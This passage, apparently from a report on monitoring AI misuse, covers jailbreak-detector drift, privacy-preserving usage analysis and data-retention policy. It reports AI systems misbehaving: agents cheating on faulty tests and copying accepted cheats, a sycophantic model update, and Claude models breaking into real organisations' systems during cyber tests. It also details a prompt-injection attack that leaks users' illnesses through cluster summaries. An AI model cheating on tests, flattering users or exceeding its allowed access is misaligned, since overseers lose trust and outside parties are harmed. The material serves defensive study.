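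In 86.8% of 800 test runs with four classifiers and five kinds of change, the alarm went off after the change and didn't go off in a matching run without one. The average delay ranged from 24 to 94 items, depending on the classifier and the change. But these changes were easy to detect, because the traffic switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong didn't measure whether the alarm detects a drop in a classifier's accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as common in more varied traffic, unless the alarm's threshold was set using traffic of that kind.

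### Classifiers that go out of date

A classifier can get worse even if nobody touches it, because attackers change their methods. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this with ten months of dated prompts, from February to December 2023. No provider would share its traffic, so the researchers assembled a substitute:

- Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Using 188 archived copies of the site, the researchers estimated each template's votes on every day.
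- For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks. Half the time they favored templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.
- They added 900 jailbreaks, mostly from forums, and inserted a different harmful request into each template that lacked one.
- They took 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, which Khilar also used.

A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it caught an average of 95.8% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining it every week on new human labels raised the average to 99.7%. Retraining it on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, worked equally well.

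Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could recognize most new ones before it was trained on them. When the researchers started with one week of labeled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector did slightly worse than one they never retrained (97.5% against 98.0%, at a 1% false positive rate), because it had trained on too many of its own wrong labels.

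The slow pace may also reflect the data. JailbreakChat supplied only 76 distinct templates, and the researchers left out attacks spread over several turns. When they tried two automated attack methods that were absent from the detector's training data, it caught only 12% of the prompts from one and 9% from the other. If attackers suddenly adopted methods like these, a provider would see few extra flags, and perhaps fewer than before if the older methods were abandoned.

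Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. When a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the jailbreak template from the request. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests into the template and counts the different kinds of harm in the replies. If it finds five or more, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. The monitor caught 59% of the prompts from one unseen method and 40% from the other. It flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, which is too many for automatic blocking but may be acceptable when the goal is to find examples for analysts to check.

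Weekly retraining makes trends harder to analyze because each week's scores come from a different classifier. Running one frozen classifier on a small sample would make the weeks comparable, but that classifier would gradually go out of date. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* suggests retraining only when needed. Its detector flags when incoming attacks have changed enough to justify adding a new type of attack or resetting thresholds.

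A classifier's error rates also depend on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, used a curated set of written instructions to set thresholds that should flag 5% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it monitored. Across five detectors and four models, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5% on WildChat. A false positive rate measured on a curated test set is therefore a poor choice for the formula.

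Resetting the thresholds on real prompts mostly fixed the false positives but revealed that the detectors missed almost all attacks of some kinds. On Llama-2, at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, the same detector caught only 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks, despite an AUC of 0.942. It caught the whole family at a looser threshold that flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, because the family's scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold. A provider that adjusts its threshold to keep false flags steady can therefore lose nearly all its recall for one kind of attack while its overall flag rate hardly changes.

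### Changes in models that companies noticed late

Published cases of models changing or misbehaving give some idea of who notices first:

| Case | First to notice | The company's own checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Some expert testers, before launch | Tests and user trials looked good |
| Three bugs affecting Claude, August–September 2025 | Users | Evaluations missed the decline |
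| Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Users | Evaluations didn't reproduce it at first |
| Claude breaking into real systems during tests, from April 2026 | Staff reviewing stored transcripts in July | Usual classifiers and monitoring weren't running |

Telemetry wasn't the first sign of trouble in any of these cases, though it may have helped confirm the ChatGPT problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its evaluations were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. After the rollout finished on April 25, two days of usage data, internal signals and user feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI began rolling the update back on April 28.

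OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. These ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the update could score well for being sycophantic. A measure that users influence directly is weak evidence that a model has improved, and a provider should check it against samples labeled by someone other than the users.

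The 2025 Claude bugs were in the systems that run the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler fault. The routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dates the earliest problem to August 5 and the fix to September 4, and says detailed user reports helped find the bugs.

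According to Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs affected them differently. Replaying the same prompts on each kind could have helped isolate the bugs. To compare the hardware using live traffic, the provider would have to record which kind produced each reply, because the model version alone wouldn't show the difference.

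The model version would have been just as unhelpful in the 2026 case. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
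- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made coding worse. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Staff had trouble reproducing the deletion bug, partly because the versions they were using included unrelated experiments. In a broader set of evaluations run later, the short-answer instruction lowered results on one test by 3%. None of the changes affected customers who used the models directly through the API. A provider could use those customers as a comparison group, since a fault in the model itself should affect both groups.

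The most serious case came from safety testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude had to find hidden information on a simulated network. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, stopping when it concluded the target was real.

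The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and found all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 stored runs. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything, although the package registry's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour.

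Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behavior. But a review of scores alone might have missed the incidents, because every run was an attempted attack and most would probably have scored high on a cyber classifier. The six runs stood out because their targets were on the public internet. They were also only about 1 run in 23,500, far too few to shift an overall flag rate.

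The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, this time with internet access the testers had deliberately provided.

### Agents that copy one another

Every calculation so far in this section assumes that sessions are independent, but AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents were told not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task that couldn't be completed. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated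 too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, especially before the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbors' work. One agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents gave no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. A provider watching flags would have seen them nearly triple even though the model, users and instructions stayed the same.

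This behavior makes a flag count less reliable than it looks. Statisticians account for similar behavior within groups with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely its members' behavior matches, from 0 for independent members to 1 for identical ones. If agents work in teams of 16 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 8.5, so 1,600 sessions provide about as much evidence as 188 independent ones. If teams like these produced all the flags in the cumulative-sum example, the daily count would normally vary by about 50 instead of 17. The day with 340 flags would be unremarkable, and a limit of 70 would cause frequent false alarms. The provider could count affected teams instead of sessions, or set the limit using past data in which agents already worked in teams.

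Replaying prompts can fail for the same reason. A single agent with an empty record would usually behave honestly, so the model would appear unchanged. One sentence in the instructions can alter the result. When single agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. A replay therefore has to include the original instructions and whatever the agent had read from its teammates.

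The experiments don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Switching a team of agents to another model could therefore change the flag rate far more than tests of single agents would predict.

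## Studying usage in aggregate without reading conversations

To explain a change in flags, a provider usually has to find out what users are asking for. There are far too many messages for staff to read, and even a sample would reveal what people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Anthropic's tool Clio, introduced by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), has a language model read the conversations and normally shows analysts only descriptions of large groups of them. Other large providers now have similar tools.

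### How Clio groups conversations

Clio takes a sample of conversations and processes it in these steps:

1. A small Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Each answer, called a facet, is at most two sentences long and should leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Clio turns one of the facets, such as the user's request, into an embedding.
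3. It sorts the embeddings into clusters using k-means, a standard method. K-means assigns each embedding to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. It drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
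6. Another model rates how private each description is, from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes those that contain private information.

Claude also groups the clusters into broader categories for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, its developers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set of harmful conversations, partly because Claude was evasive about the subjects. When people checked clusters of real conversations, they found that on average 3% of each cluster did not clearly belong, though many of these mismatches were subtle.

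In the privacy test, about 10% of 5,000 real conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of their summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. However, these figures come from the automated auditor, which was 98% accurate on examples that Anthropic had prepared, and those examples didn't include deliberate attacks on Clio.

### Finding mistakes in the safety classifiers

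Tamkin and colleagues used Clio on 500,000 conversations to look for harm that Anthropic's safety classifiers had missed and harmless topics they had flagged. Claude gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so they mostly agreed about which clusters were worrying. The disagreements were more useful:

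| Cluster | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
| Uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content | 60% flagged |
| "Unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes | 31% flagged |
| Résumés and job applications | Wrongly flagged |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | Wrongly flagged |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters | Wrongly flagged |
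| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | Wrongly flagged |

The résumés may have caused false flags because, like attempts to track or target someone, they contain a lot of personal information. A provider could add examples like these to the classifier's training data.

The comparison assumes Claude's concern score is correct. In a check of 200 conversations, Claude's ranking was close to human reviewers' ranking (a correlation of 0.84), but the comparison would miss any harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got harmful help, since the model may have refused.

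### Coordinated accounts that Clio exposed

Clio also found three kinds of coordinated or commercial abuse. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators removed the accounts after concluding that they were coordinated. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude.

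Several of these operations varied their text enough to evade simple text matching, but Clio grouped them by meaning. Staff then reviewed the accounts, because Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

These searches did not use all of Clio's privacy protections. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to accounts. The cases are therefore good evidence that clustering can expose campaigns, but not that it can do so with all the privacy protections on.

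### What providers use now

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR used it in 2026 to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote the questions but never saw the conversations. When a run reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its safety team.

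Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe several comparable systems:

| System | How it groups conversations | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | Clusters of similar summaries | Removal of personal details, minimum cluster sizes, audit |
| OpenAI | Five classifiers with fixed labels, up to 333 each | Removal of personal details, results aggregated over 100 users |
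| Microsoft, for health conversations | A language model groups and names them | Removal of personal details, summaries that avoid the user's words |
| Google's ATLAS | Summaries sorted into categories | Removal of personal details |
| Google's Urania | Clusters described by keywords | Differential privacy |

Fixed labels make it easier to compare one month with the next, but clusters can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to label, because they form around whatever users are doing.

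Minimum sizes don't always hide small groups. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the tool hides the last category, a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Differential privacy prevents this by adding small random errors to the published numbers.

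### Differential privacy and a cluster of 12 accounts

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an analyst sees. A method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ by one record and any set of possible results:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. With ε = 1, including a record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. δ (delta) allows a very small exception to this limit and is zero in the example below.

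Suppose a cluster contains 12 flagged accounts and each account can appear in only one cluster. The provider adds a random whole number to the count, using the discrete Laplace distribution:

P(noise = x) = (1 − e^(−ε)) ÷ (1 + e^(−ε)) × e^(−ε|x|)

With ε = 1, the published count is 12 about 46% of the time and between 9 and 15 about 97% of the time. The probability of publishing 14 is 6.3%. If one of the accounts had been absent, the true count would have been 11 and that probability would have been 2.3%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2.7, the most that ε = 1 allows. An observer who sees 14 therefore learns little about whether a particular account was in the cluster, but can still conclude that the cluster contains roughly 11 to 17 flagged accounts.

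That conclusion becomes impossible as ε gets smaller:

| ε for the count | Noise at least 95% of the time | Chance that an empty cluster shows 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 3 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 0.5 | Within 6 | 1 in 650 |
| 0.1 | Within 30 | 16% |
| 0.04 | Within 75 | 32% |

The ε values add up when one account contributes to several results, so a provider may need a small ε for each count even if its overall guarantee is looser. If an account can appear in ten clusters and the provider wants a total ε of 1, each count gets only 0.1. With that much noise, a published count of 12 could easily come from an empty cluster.

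### Urania and the detail it loses

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied differential privacy to a whole system like Clio. Urania adds noise when it chooses the cluster centers and again when it measures each cluster's size, and it skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. In each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most common keywords. That model never reads the conversations, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on its ability to leave out private details.

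The researchers measured how many topics from an ordinary Clio-like system Urania could recover. The totals below add up the ε values for all its steps:

| Total ε | Largest change in probability from one conversation | Topics recovered | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 90.7% | – |
| 17 | 24 million times | 72.3% | About 3,700 |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 46.1% | About 3,300 |
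| 8 | 3,000 times | 27.1% | – |
| 5 | 148 times | 7.8% | About 300 |

Even the strictest setting in the table gives far weaker privacy than ε = 1, and it loses more than 90% of the topics. The study couldn't determine which kinds of topic disappeared first. A language model preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones in 62–70% of comparisons, but this is little evidence about the lost topics. When the model scored the descriptions separately, it rated both kinds below 1.4 out of 5 on average.

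Much larger groups can tolerate much more noise. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*. They reported a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their statistics and left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Their roughly 800 clusters averaged about 2,600 conversations each. If the entire ε went to one count, an error of 75 would change the average cluster's count by only 3%.

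Newer methods recover more detail but still struggle with rare categories. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, sort conversations by several attributes and release an artificial table with similar statistics. On public chat data, the table gave correct answers to 12.7 percentage points more questions, on average, than the best earlier method. SHIP publishes a category found in the data only if its noisy count passes this threshold:

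threshold = 1 + σ × z

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z is the number of standard deviations that the noise would exceed with probability δ. With σ = 5 and δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 25. If the analyst wants five attributes with three levels of detail each, SHIP must divide the same privacy allowance among 15 steps, which raises the threshold to about 103. Chen and colleagues use a language model to suggest categories that the data search may have missed. This helps with rare topics that are already familiar, but the model would have to guess to suggest a new kind of misuse.

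### Getting private details out of the summaries

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outside attacker could make a Clio-like system reveal someone's illness. They ran a copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations, adding one invented medical conversation at a time. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom.

The attack exploits the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's and contain prompt injections telling the models to keep medical details in the summaries. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the system publishes a description that may name the illness. Otherwise, the cluster is too small and the system drops it.

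When the copy of Clio used Claude models, the attacker could read an illness from the descriptions in 17 of 100 cases and was right every time. With Qwen models, the attacker could read one in 65 cases and was right in 98% of them. An informed guess without the descriptions was right about 22% of the time. The attack became harder as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it worked on 2% of targets when the system used Claude.

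The privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that leaked an illness, and gave more than half of them the top privacy rating. Its stated reasons were that they contained no names and that details such as age and gender were common, but together those details were enough for someone who already knew the person to recognize them.

Differential privacy worked better. With Claude models, the attack's share of correct answers fell from 100% to 48% against a version of Urania with ε = 25. This setting lets one conversation make a result up to 72 billion times as likely, so the test shows that noise can disrupt this attack even when the formal guarantee is almost meaningless.

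When the researchers reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it but questioned whether the attack was feasible. It said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. For its outside research program, it also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published clusters. The specialists couldn't identify anyone in the two weeks they had, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

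Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because it announces the sampling period only afterward, and the conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send Claude millions of conversations.

Sampling seems to be the stronger defense. If a study uses 1% of conversations, an attacker can plant 5,000 to get about 50 into the sample, but the target's own conversation still has only a 1% chance of being included. Sampling therefore makes it hard to attack a chosen person, but it protects less against an attacker who targets many people and needs only a few successes.

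### Campaigns are often small groups

The protections that hide individuals also hide small campaigns. The 12 flagged accounts in the example would be visible with ε = 1, but not if the provider also required a noisy count of at least 50. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, which would hide larger campaigns too. It also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so one description could cover both a campaign and unrelated activity.

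Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because attackers could use it to estimate how much they could do without forming a cluster of their own. Facebook likewise keeps its thresholds for fake likes secret. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find an isolated case of misuse, however extreme.

A campaign with thousands of accounts could pass the minimum, but its description might look like that of an ordinary popular topic. The privacy protections remove most of the evidence that would distinguish the two, such as links between accounts. The provider could treat the cluster as a lead, but would then need a search that keeps account identities, as the real-time monitor of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues does.

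Adding noise limits the tracing of prompt injections to the most widespread sources. In the earlier example with a million pages, eleven flags made a page stand out. Adding noise with ε = 1 to each page's count would raise that threshold to 20. If one session can add a flag to ten pages, each count gets an ε of 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 179. An injection that reaches thousands of users might still be visible, but one sent to 20 employees would not.

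Privacy protections interfere least with drift detection because it uses totals for the whole service or for large groups. In the earlier example, a service with 300 flags a day had a normal daily variation of about 17, and noise with ε = 1 would barely change that. The provider should track drift by counting fixed categories rather than clusters, because Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic's instructions also encourage Claude to describe harm clearly, which can make a cluster look worse than most of its conversations.

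Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. Protecting an account over time is harder, because an account used every day could affect 30 daily counts in a month. If each account can add at most one flag a day, a total ε of 1 for the month allows only 1/30 per day. The daily count would then vary by about 46 instead of 17, and the provider would need roughly seven times as many days to detect the same increase.

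## Who may keep scores and transcripts, and for how long

A provider needs records that identify accounts, not just noisy totals, to link the parts of a campaign or reopen an old flag. How long it may keep those records depends on its own terms, its contracts with customers and the law.

### What providers keep now

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs", so scores and text normally have the same limit. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

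When Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, its privacy terms let it keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. For as long as five years, Anthropic could know that an account had scored high but be unable to check why. If a classifier had flagged the earlier request to wipe a billing ledger, a reviewer in the third year might see a high score and the use of a remote shell, but not the conversation that could show whether the user was cleaning up or destroying evidence. Anthropic also couldn't rescore the request with a better classifier.

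Providers can also keep scores under zero data retention. Anthropic's zero-retention terms exempt safety classifier results, which the company keeps to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from the logs of zero-retention customers, but its terms don't specify whether classifier outputs count as customer content. OpenAI does keep any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review it.

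How much a provider loses when it deletes the text depends on what it wants to find:

| Task | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Noticing drift | Daily totals, with no account names |
| Adding up evidence about one account | Scores and times for that account |
| Linking accounts by card or device | Account details and times |
| Grouping similar requests from different accounts | Text, or embeddings made from it |
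| Checking whether a flag was right | Text |

In the earlier example, a weekly alarm goes off in 21% of campaign weeks. The provider can detect the campaign from stored alarm results alone, but this takes about ten weeks. If it deletes text after 30 days, an investigator who opens the case in week ten can read text from only the last four weeks or so.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers of its strongest models to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention could keep it only on other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of reworded versions of the same prompt. Anthropic also cited espionage and data extortion campaigns.

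By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do so. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

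Instead of following Anthropic, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, which it said could find patterns across requests without giving its staff access to the text. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

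On September 1, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this change, because the 30-day rule is still the default. Anthropic also added Fable 5.2 to its *Covered Models* on November 9. The temporary arrangement covers eligible customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for example in response to misuse. Live classifiers and enforcement still apply.

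The remaining disagreement is mainly about who should hold the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the Chinese trade article *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026), said in August that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider the alert. Gogia also pointed out that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information. Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position with its September announcement.

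### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began introducing the system to API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide that summarizes OpenAI's technical instructions. OpenAI's current terms also refer customers to a technical white paper. For a customer with zero data retention, the system works like this:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
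2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert.

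OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a setup in which OpenAI stores the encrypted text and the customer controls the keys. With customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record.

Software still has to read the text to compare one request with another. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, covers two technologies that could let software do this without letting staff read the text. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a computer's hardware that the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. The customer would still have to trust the hardware and the approved program, but would depend less on what the provider's staff say they do. Each software update would need a new approval, and Tetali lists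 updates among the challenges.

Storing only the requests that the classifier refers or the sampling rule selects may limit what the system can find. Suppose an attacker divides a task into five innocent-looking requests and the classifier refers none of them. If the sampling rule selects 1% of such requests at random, the chance that the system stores two or more of the five is about 1 in 1,000. A higher sampling rate would help, but the customer would have to store more sensitive text.

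OpenAI can also make some models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. It can then apply either Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted text on infrastructure it manages, and its staff don't review the text unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can apply if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read text that its classifiers have flagged. Although giving notice is fair to honest customers, it would also alert a dishonest customer that an investigation may be under way.

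### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The company says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many of them understood why it wanted to keep data but found the retention difficult to accept. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own trained staff to review any flags.

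The customer can choose any of three options: storing the data in its own cloud account, managing the encryption keys, or having no human review by Anthropic. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send flags directly to the customer. The Stack notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

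Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in late November. Neither company has published detection rates comparing its new system with ordinary retention.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who controls the keys | Who can review a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | Anthropic or the cloud provider by default; eligible customers can add their own | Approved Anthropic staff |
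| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | Customer-managed keys available | Customer; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep flagged text | Not specified | OpenAI staff |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Customer's cloud account | Customer | Customer |

### Linking accounts at different customers

Both companies cite activity spread across accounts as a reason for their systems. But accounts are much easier to compare when they all belong to one customer, because that customer's storage contains all their records.

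The monitor in the earlier example reviews a cluster once three related requests have suspicious enough scores. If the three accounts belong to different customers, each customer's storage contains only one of the requests, so a monitor that reads each store separately will never find three. It would have to combine the texts or compare something made from them, such as embeddings. Embeddings can reveal a lot about the original text, so taking them out of the customer's storage would weaken the privacy protection.

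In their announcements, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether its system compares text across customers. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks, but says only that its system analyzes "related interactions". Anthropic says detection requires comparing data "across time and accounts", but those could all be accounts within one organization.

Ordinary retention makes these comparisons easier, but the records aren't always kept in one place. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, for example, the retained text stays with that provider.

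Even without the text, a provider could compare alerts with payment details, network addresses and times. If requests from one unusual address cause the same kind of alert for three customers within an hour, the provider has a reason to contact all three. This would help most with stolen credentials, since each customer would want to know. It wouldn't help with requests that never caused an alert.

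### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to information about an identifiable person, so a score attached to a person's account is personal data even after the provider deletes the conversation. Daily totals usually aren't personal data if they can't be traced to anyone.

GDPR applies only to personal data, which excludes much proprietary data, and it doesn't ban storage in general. CX Today nonetheless reports that regulated businesses couldn't use Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements. For a bank or law firm, confidentiality duties and contracts may be the bigger obstacle. Where the data is personal, several GDPR rules matter.

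A company must collect data for a specified purpose and can't later use it for an incompatible one. If a provider collects scores to detect abuse, reusing them for advertising would be hard to justify. Using them to check whether a new classifier makes more mistakes is much closer to the original purpose.

**Storage time.** The GDPR sets no fixed number of days, but a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. A provider that keeps scores for seven years should be able to explain how a six-year-old score still helps. It might help identify a repeat offender, but if the classifier has changed several times and the text is gone, the score is weak evidence. For drift detection, the provider could remove the account names and keep the totals.

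**Legitimate interest.** A company can process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary, and people's rights don't outweigh that interest. The law's introductory text lists fraud prevention and network security as possible legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gave improving cybersecurity as another example in its December 2024 opinion on developing and using AI models. The opinion doesn't set retention periods for abuse logs.

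Necessity is likely to be the hardest part to show. If Private Safety Processing catches as much misuse as ordinary retention, a provider will struggle to argue that it must hold readable text itself. The argument for central storage is stronger if Private Safety Processing misses campaigns spread across customers. Published detection rates would therefore help regulators and customers judge whether central storage is necessary. Conversations can also contain health information or political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Legitimate interest alone isn't enough to process these.

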